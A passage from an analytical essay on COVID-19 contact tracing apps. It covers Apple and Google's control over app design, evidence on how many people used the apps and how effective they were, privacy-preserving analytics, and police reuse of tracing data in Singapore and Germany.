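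Governments that accepted the companies' terms also complained. A representative of Latvia, which adopted the Apple and Google system, said talks ran into "a Silicon Valley-built brick wall" and asked why companies should tell an elected government what its app could contain.

### The update of April 2021

The second British app had a feature that did not use Bluetooth. Visitors to a pub or shop could scan a barcode on a poster at the door, and the app would log the visit on the phone. If the local authority later marked the venue as a virus hotspot, every phone that had logged a visit at the relevant time would find the match and alert its owner. Local authorities rarely used the feature, partly because many were unsure what they were supposed to do.

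In April 2021, as shops and outdoor pubs were about to reopen, the government wanted to automate the process. The app would ask users who tested positive to upload their logs of places they had visited, though they could decline. If enough infected people had visited the same place on the same day, the app would tell other visitors to watch for symptoms or get tested. BBC News' *NHS Covid-19 app update blocked for breaking Apple and Google's rules* reported that the two companies refused to release the update and left the old version in their stores. Every health authority using exposure notification had agreed not to collect location data through its app, and a list of places someone has visited is location data even if they type or scan it in voluntarily.

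The government had signed these terms, so it had little reason to be surprised. An exception for England and Wales would also have encouraged other countries to ask for their own. Scotland had avoided the problem the previous December by putting its venue log in a separate app, Check In Scotland. The companies' rule stopped a health authority from combining contact tracing and a venue log in one app, but the authority could still collect visit histories in a separate one.

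In 2020, the operating system gave a centralised app no way to read out the phone's contacts through the new interface. For the update, the British programmers had written a working function to upload the venue logs. Only a contract and Apple and Google's control of their app stores kept it off people's phones, and the companies could have approved it immediately. *Apple and Google flex privacy muscles* (Meyer, 2021) quotes Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, who supported the refusal. Killock thought the companies' ability to overrule the government "should make us concerned", but was just as worried by the government's appetite for surveillance powers and personal data.

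### The argument about sovereignty

Sharon's objection to the companies' role would apply even if exposure notification protected personal data perfectly. It draws on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who divided social life into spheres such as health, education and political office, each with its own standards for distributing what people value. Walzer accepted some inequality within a sphere, but he called it tyranny when people used an advantage in one sphere to gain power in another, for example if winning an election also got a politician better medical care.

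1. Apple and Google have a legitimate advantage in digital technology, because they are good at making it.

2. Tracing contacts by phone depends on this technology, so health authorities could not do it well without the companies' cooperation.

3. The companies used that dependence to set the conditions under which the apps could exist. Some of these conditions were choices about public health, such as whether epidemiologists could study a central record of contacts.

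4. In a democracy, people who answer to the public should make such choices. Voters can remove a health minister, but they have no say in who runs Apple or Google.

5. The companies' power over these choices does not come from seeing anyone's data. They would have the same power over a system that leaked nothing.

When people debate only privacy, they can miss a transfer of public decisions to private companies. Sharon suspects that good privacy design even makes this transfer easier, because a company that has satisfied privacy experts meets less resistance when it moves into public health.

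Veale reached a similar view, although he had helped write DP-3T, on which Apple and Google based their system. He points to Google's experiments with advertising in its Chrome browser. Software on each person's device chooses which ads to show them, and little or no data leaves the device. Google would learn less about each user but could still influence what millions of them see and buy.

The third step needs the most evidence, and the French negotiations and the blocked update support it. France did not comply, however, so Chatham House overstates the case when it concludes that governments "had no choice but to comply". Veale also found it odd that states complained about their lost sovereignty while hardly trying to use the law, the normal way for a state to compel a company. A law requiring Apple to open background Bluetooth to health authorities would probably have come too late for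 the first wave, and Latvia could hardly have enforced one alone, but the European Union or a large country could have tried. Veale also saw a danger in this, since a state that can dictate the code on people's phones could also demand an end to encrypted messaging.

Sharon also argues, less convincingly, that technology companies crowd out the expertise of epidemiologists. Bluetooth signals pass through walls and cannot detect ventilation, while an experienced contact tracer would ask about both. This is a fair criticism of contact tracing by phone, but it applies equally to the first British app, which a health service designed with advice from epidemiologists at Oxford.

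It is also uncertain how much the public lost through the companies' decision. The public health experts whom Chatham House interviewed all considered centrally held data essential for epidemiology. But Thompson explains that the second British app could reveal local outbreaks, because it collected test data together with the first part of each user's postcode. Officials lost the record of who had been near whom, which would have been more useful for studying how the virus spread and more dangerous if misused.

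### What the companies prevented

The main reply to Sharon is that Apple and Google stopped states from building databases of their citizens' contacts. The companies said that opening background Bluetooth to centralised apps would set a precedent for governments that wanted to track their populations maliciously. *Digital sovereignty*, an account of the dispute by the consultancy Public Digital, reports that they also did not want to decide which governments had good enough human rights records to be trusted. A single rule for all governments spared them that decision. This reply is strongest outside the democracies that Sharon and Chatham House mostly discuss, because leaving the decision to a health ministry does not make it democratic in a country where voters cannot remove the government.

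The reply is also somewhat persuasive for Britain. The government had promised that the data in its first app would be anonymous, but leaked advice suggested that ministers could be given the ability to identify people from it. Like the companies, the elected European Parliament wanted decentralised apps, although it passed its resolution only after the companies' announcement.

Chatham House finds it ironic that Google, which collects enormous amounts of personal data for its own business, refused governments a central database on privacy grounds. This inconsistency is a reason to doubt Google's motives, but it does not make a government database any safer.

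These replies defend the companies' decision, but Sharon questions their right to make it. If a parliament had banned central contact databases, a later parliament could have amended the ban and courts could have interpreted it. A minister who disagreed with Apple could only ask Apple to reconsider. The companies used the same power over the phones to block the database in 2020 and the voluntary venue logs in 2021, though someone could reasonably think they were right the first time and wrong the second.

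### Control of data and control of infrastructure

These disputes involved control of both data, which lets its holder read it, copy it and link it to other records, and infrastructure, which lets its owner decide what a system can do, who may use it and when it stops, without seeing any of the data. In France the state held the contact data that infected users uploaded, but Apple still controlled how well the app could collect it. Under exposure notification nobody held a central record of contacts, and Apple and Google controlled the infrastructure almost entirely. They also decided which phones were too old. The British app did not work on iPhones earlier than the 6S of 2015, and Thompson's team could not change this.

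Gary Davis, who was responsible for privacy at Apple, gave an example of the second kind of control at an online seminar in 2020. He said that the companies could disable the system region by region "when no longer needed". Davis was offering a safeguard that privacy campaigners had asked for, since they wanted the apps to end with the pandemic. But it also let the two companies decide when a region no longer needed its contact tracing app, which a health authority would normally decide.

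Companies that control the infrastructure can also gain control of the data. The computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman, whom Sharon cites, warned that by building contact tracing into the operating system, Apple and Google had created a dormant tool for mass surveillance, which they could easily convert to a centralised design. They would need only to send out an update, so the contacts stayed on the phone only as long as the companies chose to keep them there. But a change to the operating system would affect every phone and outside researchers might notice it, whereas the operator of a central server could misuse the data on it in secret.

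Phone owners could refuse the system, but neither they nor their governments could change how it worked. The function was off by default on a phone without a tracing app, and anyone who had installed one could turn the function off in the settings, according to Full Fact's *The Covid-19 track and trace app has not been automatically downloaded* (2020).

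## Adoption and effectiveness: how many people used the apps and what they achieved

Most governments made their apps voluntary, and in most of those countries the majority of people never used one. Each person who went without the app also made it less useful to everyone else, because it could warn someone about contact with an infected person only if both people had it.

### Why uptake counts twice

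Suppose that a share p of the population uses an app, and that users mix at random with everyone else. The chance that an infected person has the app is p, and the chance that the person they meet has it is also p. The app therefore covers about this share of all contacts:

p × p = p²

A contact tracing app covers a share of contacts equal to the square of its uptake, so doubling the number of users quadruples the coverage. At 28% uptake an app covers about 8% of contacts, and at 60% it covers 36%. In *Digital contact tracing/notification for SARS-CoV-2*, Masel, Petrie and colleagues (2023), some of whom had worked on the Singaporean and Indian apps, collected uptake rates from several countries. The last column of the table squares these rates to give the share of contacts covered.

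| Country | Share of population using the app | Contacts covered if users mix at random |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | over 90% | over 81% |
| Germany | 34% | 12% |
| England and Wales | 28% | 8% |
| Switzerland | 19% | 4% |
| New Zealand | 13% | 2% |
| Netherlands | 10–16% | 1–3% |
| Canada | 8% | under 1% |

In practice, people whose friends have an app are more likely to install it, which raises coverage above p². Coverage also depends on uptake among people likely to catch the virus, which can be lower than in the general population. *Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness*, which covers the Western Pacific, reports that 22% of infected people in New South Wales used the Australian app, compared with 44% of the general public.

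*Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing* (Elmokashfi, Sundnes and colleagues, 2021) added to this calculation how often phones detect each other. It used data from Norway's first app, Smittestopp, which sent its records to a central server. Over 18 days the app logged 26 million contacts between about 545,000 phones. An iPhone detected another iPhone only 54% of the time, but the server pooled both phones' records, so one detection was enough. The chance that at least one phone detected the other was 1 − 0.46², or 79%, and for a typical mix of phones it was about 80%. At 60% uptake, the app would therefore detect about 0.36 × 0.8, or 29%, of all contacts. A decentralised app cannot pool records like this, because Ben's phone must itself receive Anna's identifiers.

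The calculation assumes that the two phones succeed or fail independently. If two locked iPhones tended to miss each other at the same time, 79% is too high. Testers measured 4% for the first British app, which is a reason to suspect that this happened.

On this curve, an app with half as many users would have about a quarter of the effect, which could still be worth having. The curve has no threshold at 60%, the uptake that Christophe Fraser had thought an app would need. Masel and colleagues describe an "odd obsession" with 60% as a magic number.

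### Six ways for a warning to fail

Masel and colleagues divide the path from one infection to the prevention of another into six steps:

1. The infected person has the app when they pass on the virus.
2. The person they infect has it too.
3. The app detects the encounter and judges it risky.
4. The first person gets a positive test result in time.
5. The app sends the warnings soon after the result.
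6. The second person changes their behaviour enough to avoid infecting anyone else.

If each of the six steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the app achieves 0.8⁶, or about 26%, of its possible effect. If each succeeds 40% of the time, it achieves 0.4%. A government could therefore run a successful publicity campaign, fix the app's Bluetooth problems and still prevent very few infections because its laboratories were slow.

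The fifth step failed badly in places where human contact tracers had to read out a code over the phone before an infected user could warn anyone. The tracers were overwhelmed, and many codes arrived late or never. When Washington State began sending codes by text message, the share of all recorded cases in which someone claimed a code rose from 1.8% to 9.6%. Germany later let people consent when they took the test, so their phones could send the warnings as soon as the result arrived.

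Many people who received a warning did not stay at home. In British surveys, only 11% of people told to quarantine said they had followed the rules on every recommended day. In Norway, an estimated 28% of people without symptoms complied for at least one day, and in the Netherlands, an estimated 40% of app users complied. Some European countries made this worse by paying people to quarantine if a human tracer had contacted them, but not if an app had.

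### England and Wales

The most detailed evidence that an app prevented infections comes from the second NHS app. Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021), in *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*, studied its first three months, from 24 September 2020. They counted about 16.5 million regular users, 28% of the population and nearly half of the people with a suitable phone. About 560,000 users tested positive, 72% of them agreed to warn their contacts, and the app sent 1.7 million warnings. About 6% of the people who received a warning went on to test positive, compared with 6.9% of the close contacts found by human tracers, so the app identified people at risk about as well as the tracers did.

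The researchers estimated the number of prevented cases in two ways. The first was a model that multiplied the number of warnings by the share of recipients who were infected, the share of their infectious period that remained, the effect of quarantine, and the number of later infections each infected recipient would have started. This gave 284,000 prevented cases, with a range of 108,000 to 450,000. In the same period, 1.9 million people tested positive.

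This estimate depends heavily on the last factor. Six per cent of 1.7 million is about 102,000 infected people, so the estimate implies that the app prevented nearly three cases for each infected person it warned. This is plausible in a growing epidemic, because preventing one infection in October also prevents the chain of infections that would have followed. But it relies on the assumption that, without the app, the extra infections would not have changed the course of the epidemic in other ways, for example by bringing on an earlier lockdown. The effect of quarantine was also uncertain. Survey estimates of compliance ranged from 11% to over 80%, and the researchers assumed that quarantine prevented 61% of transmission.

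The second method compared neighbouring local authorities with different levels of uptake. Areas with more users were more rural and less poor, and uptake was correlated with case numbers from before the launch. The researchers therefore compared only neighbours with similar case numbers before the launch. Each additional percentage point of uptake was associated with 2.3% fewer cases, which implied that the app prevented 594,000 cases (range 317,000 to 914,000).

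The researchers had not assigned the app to areas at random, so cautious behaviour in places with many users could explain part of this result. One secondary analysis found slightly more cases where uptake was higher during the first weeks. Several of the researchers had built the app or advised the health department on it.

A change to the app's settings provides better evidence of cause and effect. At the end of October 2020 its developers lowered the threshold for a warning, and the app then sent 2.9 times as many warnings per infected user. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) reports that the estimated effect rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. The model was bound to show a rise because it multiplies by the number of warnings, but the comparison of neighbours did not use the warnings, and its estimate still rose by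 a factor of 2.4. Caution among app users could explain this only if they had become more cautious at about the same time. However, the estimate for the weeks before the change was imprecise, so the true increase could have been much larger or smaller.

Kendall and colleagues extended the model to the app's first year and estimated that it prevented about 1 million cases (range 450,000 to 1.4 million), 44,000 hospital admissions and 9,600 deaths (range 4,600 to 13,000). They could not repeat the comparison of neighbours because people had begun to travel more between areas, and immunity from vaccines and earlier infections complicated the comparison. They assumed that people who received a warning cut their risky contacts by 60% until the Delta variant arrived in spring 2021, and by 40% after that.

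After an update in December 2020 fixed faults in the counting, the number of users settled at a lower figure of about 13.5 million, or 23% of the population. Between 71% and 88% of users had contact tracing switched on. If the share was 80%, only about 18% of the population was taking part, and the app covered about 3% of contacts rather than 8%. This does not directly affect the model's estimates, because they start from the number of warnings sent.

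The number of users rose to 18 million by July 2021, after the government required visitors to some venues to leave their details, which they could do with the app's venue log. That summer the app sent so many warnings that newspapers wrote of a "pingdemic". The number of phones with contact tracing switched on fell from 13.9 million in late June to 10.6 million in September.

### Australia and France

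Australia's app, COVIDSafe, had the same headline uptake as the NHS app but achieved almost nothing. Its centralised design was based on Singapore's protocol. By October 2020, 7.1 million people, or 28% of the population, had registered. Abt Associates' *Evaluation of the Operation and Effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2021), commissioned by the health department, followed the 620 people aged 13 or over who caught the virus in Australia and whose cases New South Wales recorded between May and October 2020.

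Of these 620 people, 137 had the app active for at least part of their infectious period. Contact tracers obtained app data from 92 of them, which showed 205 possible close contacts. The tracers checked all 205 and found that 126 did not meet the definition of a close contact. They already knew about 62 of the remaining 79, so the app contributed 17 new contacts. The tracers had followed up 25,386 contacts by ordinary methods. Figures from the national agency that ran the app showed more possible contacts, and the evaluators could not explain the difference. But even in their most favourable scenario, the app found less than 2% of the state's close contacts.

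Low uptake explains only part of this. All 92 people had the app, so only uptake among their contacts could have limited the results. The tracers found an average of 41 close contacts per case across the state. If 28% of those contacts had been carrying a working app, it should have found about 11 per case, but it found 0.86. Some of the gap arose because the tracers also counted people who had spent two hours in the same closed room, while the app looked only for people within 1.5 metres. Faulty detection probably explains much of the rest. Apple's restriction on background Bluetooth affected COVIDSafe too, and Android users had to switch on location services, although the app did not record their location.

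The app also made more work for the contact tracers it was meant to help. Privacy rules prevented them from downloading the data, so they read it on a screen and typed it into their own systems. *Effectiveness evaluation of digital contact tracing for COVID-19 in New South Wales* reports that tracers did not consider the app useful. In Victoria the app found no new contacts, but this is weaker evidence against it because the state was in a strict lockdown and people met few strangers. When the government closed the app in August 2022, 7.9 million people had registered and 792 had uploaded their data, according to the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Fourth and final report on the operation and effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2023).

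France's StopCovid had far fewer users. Three weeks after its launch in June 2020, Cédric O, the junior minister for digital affairs, announced 1.9 million downloads. Only 68 users had reported a positive test, and 14 had received a warning. The downloads were equivalent to less than 3% of the population, so even a perfect app would have covered fewer than one in a thousand contacts. Infections were also low that month, and StopCovid had the same problem with locked iPhones as the first British app, so these figures do not show how much each cause contributed to the low number of warnings. Masel and colleagues note that France later turned to recording visits to venues.

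### Did privacy make the apps useless?

In *COVID-19 Apps Are Terrible*, law professors Bambauer and Ray (2020) blamed the American apps' failure on designs that put privacy first. Without location data, an app could not distinguish a meeting in a park from one in a crowded bar, and every warning depended on an infected user choosing to report. Bambauer and Ray called the app at the University of Arizona "destined to be useless". They wanted apps to combine Bluetooth with location and send the data to a central store, where it would be subject to strict legal limits on use and deleted after the pandemic. They also proposed rewarding participants, for example with cash or a phone voucher.

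They wrote in November 2020, six months before the first NHS results, which contradict the stronger part of their argument. The NHS app worked under the same limits, and even the lowest estimate is that it prevented about 100,000 cases in three months. Masel and colleagues report that 46% of infected people on the Arizona campus had adopted the app after an intensive publicity campaign, and 25% claimed the code needed to warn others. Masel has a financial interest in a company that distributed an app in Arizona. Even so, the design did not make the app useless, since a quarter of infected people tried to use it.

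COVIDSafe also shows that a central record of contacts was not enough to make an app effective. It is an imperfect test of what Bambauer and Ray wanted, because it did not record location and because two privacy measures, Apple's restriction and the ban on downloading data, made it less effective.

The weaker claim, that privacy limits made the apps less effective than they could have been, is more plausible. Users of the Apple and Google system could not see what time an exposure had happened, although their phones had this information, so they could not work out whether they had been wearing a mask. Masel and colleagues also describe a proposal to let users who tested positive after a warning send health authorities the key that had triggered the warning. This would have helped tracers link cases and find the events where many people caught the virus. Apple rejected the proposal as a threat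 to privacy, even though users would have had to agree to share the key. Masel and colleagues object that the rejection took away people's freedom to share their own data.

Wymant and colleagues estimated how much different improvements would have reduced cases in November and December 2020. Raising uptake by 20 percentage points would have reduced cases by a further 24%. Warning contacts automatically unless the infected user opted out would have reduced them by about 7%, as would a 20-point improvement in compliance with quarantine. Returning test results a day sooner would have reduced them by less than 4%. On these figures, giving up some privacy would have been most valuable if it had brought in many more users.

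It is doubtful that stronger privacy protection would have led many more people to use COVIDSafe. In an official Australian survey, 24% of adults who had not downloaded the app gave privacy as their main reason. But states also introduced barcodes at the doors of venues, which gave the authorities people's names and movements, and 62% of people in another survey said they always checked in. The barcodes were easy to understand, and many people needed to use them. *The acceptability and uptake of smartphone tracking for COVID-19 in Australia* also found that many more people approved of tracing apps in surveys than went on to use COVIDSafe.

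Apple and Google could have raised uptake by switching the Bluetooth exchange on by default, without collecting more data. Masel and colleagues argue that this would have done little harm to users' privacy, because nothing left the phone until its owner agreed. They suspect that the companies stood to lose more from a privacy scandal than to gain from an effective system.

### What the evaluators could not see

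Privacy also made it harder to find out whether the apps worked. Michelle Kendall, a statistician who joined the first NHS study late, wrote that her co-authors had "very little data to work with" (Kendall (2021), in *Impact of NHS COVID 19 app*). Each phone sent the NHS server one packet of data a day, with nothing to link it to the packet from the day before. The researchers could count the phones that displayed a warning on Monday and the users who tested positive on Friday, but could not tell whether they were the same people. They had to estimate the overlap from typical delays between a warning and a test. Later packets made this easier by recording whether a user who tested positive had recently received a warning, but the data still did not show whether anyone had stayed at home.

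Elmokashfi and colleagues point out that nobody could measure how well the Apple and Google system detected contacts in everyday use. They could measure this for Smittestopp, Norway's app, because it had collected contacts centrally, but Norway had suspended it in June 2020, partly over privacy. Researchers elsewhere relied on models. *The role of digital tools and emerging devices in COVID-19 contact tracing* reviewed 37 studies, of which 24 were modelling exercises. *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* adapted existing methods because data were limited, and estimated that the app prevented up to 10,894 infections and 101 deaths between March and July 2021.

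### Secure aggregation

To measure an app's effect, evaluators need to know totals, such as how many phones displayed a warning, but not which phones did. Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021) explains that the companies had designed the system so that no one, including themselves, would learn whether a particular phone had displayed a warning. They therefore used secure aggregation, a way of computing a total without seeing any individual's entry. Their technique was one that Dan Boneh and Henry Corrigan-Gibbs had invented at Stanford and described in *Prio* (2017).

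If Anna's phone displayed a warning, for example, its secret value is 1. The phone does its arithmetic modulo 101, meaning it subtracts 101 from any sum of 101 or more. It picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 7, and finds the number that brings the sum to 1. That number is 95, because 7 + 95 = 102 and 102 − 101 = 1. The phone sends 7 to one server and 95 to another. The first server learns nothing from the 7, because a phone with the value 0 could equally well have sent it, with 94 going to the second server. The second server likewise learns nothing from the 95 alone.

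Ben's phone displayed no warning, and a third phone, Clara's, did:

| Phone | Secret value | Sent to server A | Sent to server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's | 1 | 7 | 95 |
| Ben's | 0 | 60 | 41 |
| Clara's | 1 | 88 | 14 |
| Total modulo 101 | 2 | 54 | 49 |

Each server adds up the numbers it received and reveals only its total. The two totals add up to 103, which is 2 modulo 101, so two phones displayed a warning, but neither server has learned which two. A real system uses a much larger number than 101 so that the count cannot reach it and start again from zero.

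A dishonest phone could ruin the count by splitting the value 50 instead of 0 or 1, and neither server could detect this from its own half. Each phone therefore also sends a proof that its value is allowed, which the servers check together without learning the value. Privacy requires at least one honest server, because the two could reconstruct every value by combining their halves. Correct totals require both to be honest, since either could falsify its own sum. An attacker could block every honest phone except Anna's, send in false entries and subtract them from the result, which would leave Anna's value. Adding random noise, as in differential privacy, reduces what this attack reveals.

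In Exposure Notifications Private Analytics, the non-profit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) ran one of the two servers and the US National Institutes of Health ran the other. Phones sent their encrypted halves through Apple or Google, and the research organisation MITRE received the combined results and passed them to health authorities (MITRE slides, 2023). According to *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* (Geoghegan, 2022), the authorities could use the totals to adjust their settings, such as how close and how long an encounter had to be to trigger a warning.

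This technique could have solved part of the NHS researchers' problem. If a phone displayed a warning on Monday and received a positive test result on Friday, it can record a 1, and the servers can add up the values from all the phones. But researchers have to choose each question before the phones collect the data, whereas with a central database they can ask new questions later. The totals also left out anyone who had not opted in to the analytics. And a phone could not report whether its owner had stayed away from other people after a warning, which was among the most uncertain figures in the British estimates.

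## Trust and the reuse of data for other purposes

Function creep, the danger Veale saw in a central server, occurs when the organisation that collected data, or another with the power to demand it, puts the data to a new use. In a data breach, by contrast, someone steals the data or exposes it by accident. Function creep can be entirely legal, but it differs from ordinary lawful access because people were not warned about the new use. If a government announces at the start that detectives may consult contact records in murder cases, people can take that into account before they install the app.

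### TraceTogether in Singapore

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020. The app stored the codes it received on the user's phone, or later on a small wearable token, and deleted them after 25 days. If a user tested positive, the health ministry sent a PIN that authorised the upload. The contact records stayed with the user until a positive test, but the design was centralised because the government could decrypt the codes and identify the people behind them. An update in June 2020 made identification easier by registering users' national identity numbers as well as their phone numbers. That month the minister responsible, Vivian Balakrishnan, told Parliament that "this data is only used for contact tracing" (*TraceTogether Programme*, 2020).

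He was wrong, because Section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code lets the police order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation, and it made no exception for TraceTogether. The police had asked for the app's data while investigating a murder committed in May 2020. They found nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app, according to *Contact Tracing Tech Across the Data Life Cycle* (2021), in the civil service journal ETHOS.

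Balakrishnan discovered the mistake in late October, after a member of the public asked whether he was certain that the police would not use the data in murder cases. According to the news site Mothership (2021), he later described "sleepless nights" and several rounds of talks with Cabinet colleagues about exempting the data. The public learned of the mistake on 4 January 2021, when Desmond Tan (2021), a junior minister, answered an MP's question in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*. In October the government had announced that people would need TraceTogether to enter shops, restaurants and other public places. Many people therefore joined in the two months after the minister learned that his assurance was false and before the public was told.

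In *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, Balakrishnan (2021) said of the Criminal Procedure Code, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier." In *Clarification by Minister for Foreign Affairs (TraceTogether)*, the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, told the opposition leader, Pritam Singh (2021), that the police would ask for the data only in very serious cases. He conceded that this limit was left to police discretion and was not in the legislation.

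In February, Parliament passed a law limiting police use of the data. The digital ministry's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (MDDI, 2021) lists seven categories of offence for which the police could use it, including terrorism, kidnapping, killing, serious sexual assault and drug crimes that carry the death penalty. The new rules overrode all other laws, and an official who misused the data faced a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison or both. The rules gave the police less access than the old code, which covered every offence, but more than the minister had promised. *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* (Shanmugam, 2022) reports that the police had made no further requests by April 2022.

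### Luca in Germany

Luca was a privately developed app that most German states adopted to replace paper guest lists. Guests scanned a barcode when they entered a restaurant, and the app stored an encrypted record of the visit for 30 days. The restaurant could not read the record. If a guest tested positive, both the restaurant and the local health office had to agree before the office could decrypt the other guests' details, as DW explained in *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022).

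In November 2021 a man suffered a fatal fall as he left a restaurant in Mainz, and the police wanted witnesses. The health office simulated an infection at the restaurant at their request, according to reports cited in *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (Murphy, 2022). The police then contacted 21 guests. The state's data protection commissioner wrote that the operator of the Luca app had supplied the data when the health office asked for it (LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz, *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft*, 2022). The company said it had known nothing of the incident and routinely refused requests from the police. Both accounts could be true if the company treated the request as an ordinary report of an infection.

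The encryption ensured that only the health office could read the guests' details, but it could not verify whether anyone was ill, so nobody had to break it.

Germany's infection protection act allowed the use of these contact details only for tracing infections. The commissioner had read this as an absolute ban, and the Mainz prosecutors admitted that they had had no legal basis for the request. But in March 2022 the justice minister of Rhineland-Palatinate told the state parliament that the chief prosecutor's office in Koblenz had reviewed the case and found the access lawful (Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz, 2022). He offered to explain the reasoning only in a closed session. The Koblenz office weighed each case separately. It had approved the use of contact details in three other investigations, two into attempted killings and one into theft by a gang, because it thought the seriousness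 of the crimes outweighed the guests' interest in data protection. It objected only to a case in which the police had identified a man who had sexually insulted a waitress.

In all of these other cases the contact details were on paper, so function creep did not require an app, though an officer had to collect the list from the restaurant.

### Smittestopp in Norway

Norway's data protection authority intervened against the contact tracing app Smittestopp without evidence that anyone had misused its data. The app recorded GPS locations as well as Bluetooth contacts and sent both to a central server. The public health institute wanted to use them to warn people who had been exposed and to study how the population moved. European data protection law allowed this only if the intrusion was necessary and proportionate. In June 2020 the authority announced that it intended to ban the processing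 because few people were infected at the time, few used the app, the institute had not shown why it needed GPS, and users could not agree to the warnings without also agreeing to the research. The institute disagreed but stopped collecting data and deleted what it had. In December it released a new app based on the Apple and Google system.

### Whom people trusted

In *Citizens' Attitudes to Contact Tracing Apps* (2020), Horvath, Banducci and James showed participants in Britain pairs of imaginary apps with different features and asked which one they would install. Participants preferred a centralised system run by the National Health Service to a decentralised one, although the designers of DP-3T had expected a decentralised app to earn more trust. Reminding some participants about data breaches made no significant difference. The researchers suggested that trust in the health service had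 eased worries about privacy. Choosing between imaginary apps is an imperfect guide to behaviour, as the Australian surveys showed.

Many people also misunderstood what the apps recorded. For *Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools*, Huang, Tay and colleagues interviewed 4,097 patients and carers at a Singapore hospital between July 2020 and February 2021. In the first four months, about three-quarters of the remarks about TraceTogether's data security concerned the collection or tracking of users' locations, which the app did not record. Someone who believes the app tracks location can hardly compare two ways of storing Bluetooth codes, and may judge the app by who runs it. After a two-minute explanation of what contact tracing tools were for, the share willing to use one rose from 77% to 90%. But the study had no comparison group, and some people may have wanted to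 please an interviewer in a hospital.

The same interviews give some idea of the broken assurance's effect. Huang and colleagues used a program to score people's answers about their concerns by their positive and negative words, and the average score was lowest in January 2021. In January and February, 64 of 388 phrases about data security referred to the Criminal Procedure Code. Balakrishnan told Parliament that 350 people had asked the government to delete their data in the past month, while 390,000 had joined. But people increasingly needed the scheme in order to go shopping, so the number joining is weak evidence of trust. ETHOS reported that some people uninstalled the app or left their tokens at home, and suggested that the public minded the broken promise more than the loss of privacy.

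Kang, Lee and colleagues, in *The Roles of Trust in Government and Sense of Community*, surveyed 674 TraceTogether users twice, early in the scheme and again after it became compulsory. Those who trusted the government more at first later saw more benefit in the app and had fewer privacy concerns. Concern about data reuse was most closely associated with how open people thought the government was about its actions. The survey covered only one app and was not an experiment, so it cannot show that trust mattered more than the design, but it does suggest that keeping quiet for two months was a poor way to protect participation.

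### Two kinds of law

Governments took two main legal approaches to digital contact tracing. Australia, France, Italy and Switzerland adapted data protection law, which is based on collecting no more data than the purpose requires. Ghana, Israel, South Africa and South Korea used emergency or national security powers to obtain location data directly from phone companies, whether or not the phones' owners agreed. The United States passed no national law on the apps.

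The Swiss law of June 2020 was among the most specific. It required contact data to stay on users' phones, banned collecting location data, and ordered the government to publish the source code and delete data no longer needed for tracing. It also prohibited companies from rewarding people for using the app or penalising them for refusing. Australia made it a crime to use COVIDSafe data for most other purposes, to decrypt it without permission, or to make an employee install the app. Australian intelligence agencies still reportedly obtained some of the data.

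Emergency laws could be strict about purpose too. South Africa allowed the government to use its tracing database only for contact tracing, but nobody could opt out. In Israel, the domestic security agency matched phone locations with those of infected people. The Supreme Court ruled that this needed legislation, but the ruling did not end the surveillance, because the Knesset passed a law authorising it in July 2020.

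These legal approaches did not match the two designs neatly. France ran a central server under data protection law. South Africa released a decentralised app in September 2020. The app kept its contact records away from the state, but the state still had the power to collect users' locations from phone companies.

Some critics think the data protection approach discouraged people from using contact tracing apps, because governments talked so much about privacy that the public heard more about the risks than the benefits. This fits surveys in which people often said they did not use an app because they saw no benefit in it. But the explanation is hard to test by comparing countries, because phone owners in some of them could not refuse to have their data collected.

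### Closing the schemes

Most of the data protection laws set a time limit. France's decree allowed the government to keep data for up to six months after the emergency ended, so the deadline depended on whoever declared the emergency over. Italy's decree set a fixed deadline of the end of 2020, but the government later postponed it.

Singapore's law let a minister set the end date for its contact tracing system. According to MOH's *TraceTogether Data* (2023), the health ministry stopped all uploads of Bluetooth data in April 2022 and had deleted the identifiable contact data by February 2023. The government kept people's registration details for another year in case a dangerous new variant appeared. In *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), MDDI announced that the government had deleted these too and dismantled the servers.

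The one exception was the data from the 2020 murder case, which the police will keep indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence years later and they have to disclose it. This is reasonable, since the data might help the defence. But in February 2021 Balakrishnan had told Parliament that data used in an investigation would be deleted once the court proceedings were over.

Anyone can see that an app has disappeared from the app stores, but the public has to trust the government that the data has been deleted too, including any copies on backup disks. Techgoondu's *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (2024) called for an audit and noted that about 10 million visitors had also been required to use the two systems.

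Rhineland-Palatinate ended its contract with Luca, and by February 2022 it had stopped requiring restaurants to record their guests. The justice minister saw no need for further rules, partly because there would be no new contact details to misuse.

### Who could change the software, and who would notice

Supporters of decentralised designs argued that a technical limit is better than a promise, because a later government can break a promise without changing the software. Singapore is good evidence that a promise can be broken this way. The government had published TraceTogether's source code, and programmers around the world had helped to improve it (Fortune, 2021). But the police's power to obtain the data came from section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code and required no change to the app, so outsiders could not have discovered it by reading the source code.

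A decentralised app would have made the same police request much less useful. Under the Apple and Google system, officers who seized a phone would have found random codes that no government register linked to names. They could still have tried to match those codes with the keys on another suspect's phone, but only if they had that phone too.

Luca also had a technical limit, but it failed because the health office, which could decrypt the data for a legitimate purpose, agreed to do so for another purpose. Encryption of this kind still depends on whoever can unlock the data keeping a promise not to misuse it. The misuse came to light partly because the police rang the guests, who, according to Murphy, were also notified that someone had accessed their data. In Singapore, the owner of a seized phone would know about the request, but the people whose codes were on it might never hear of it.

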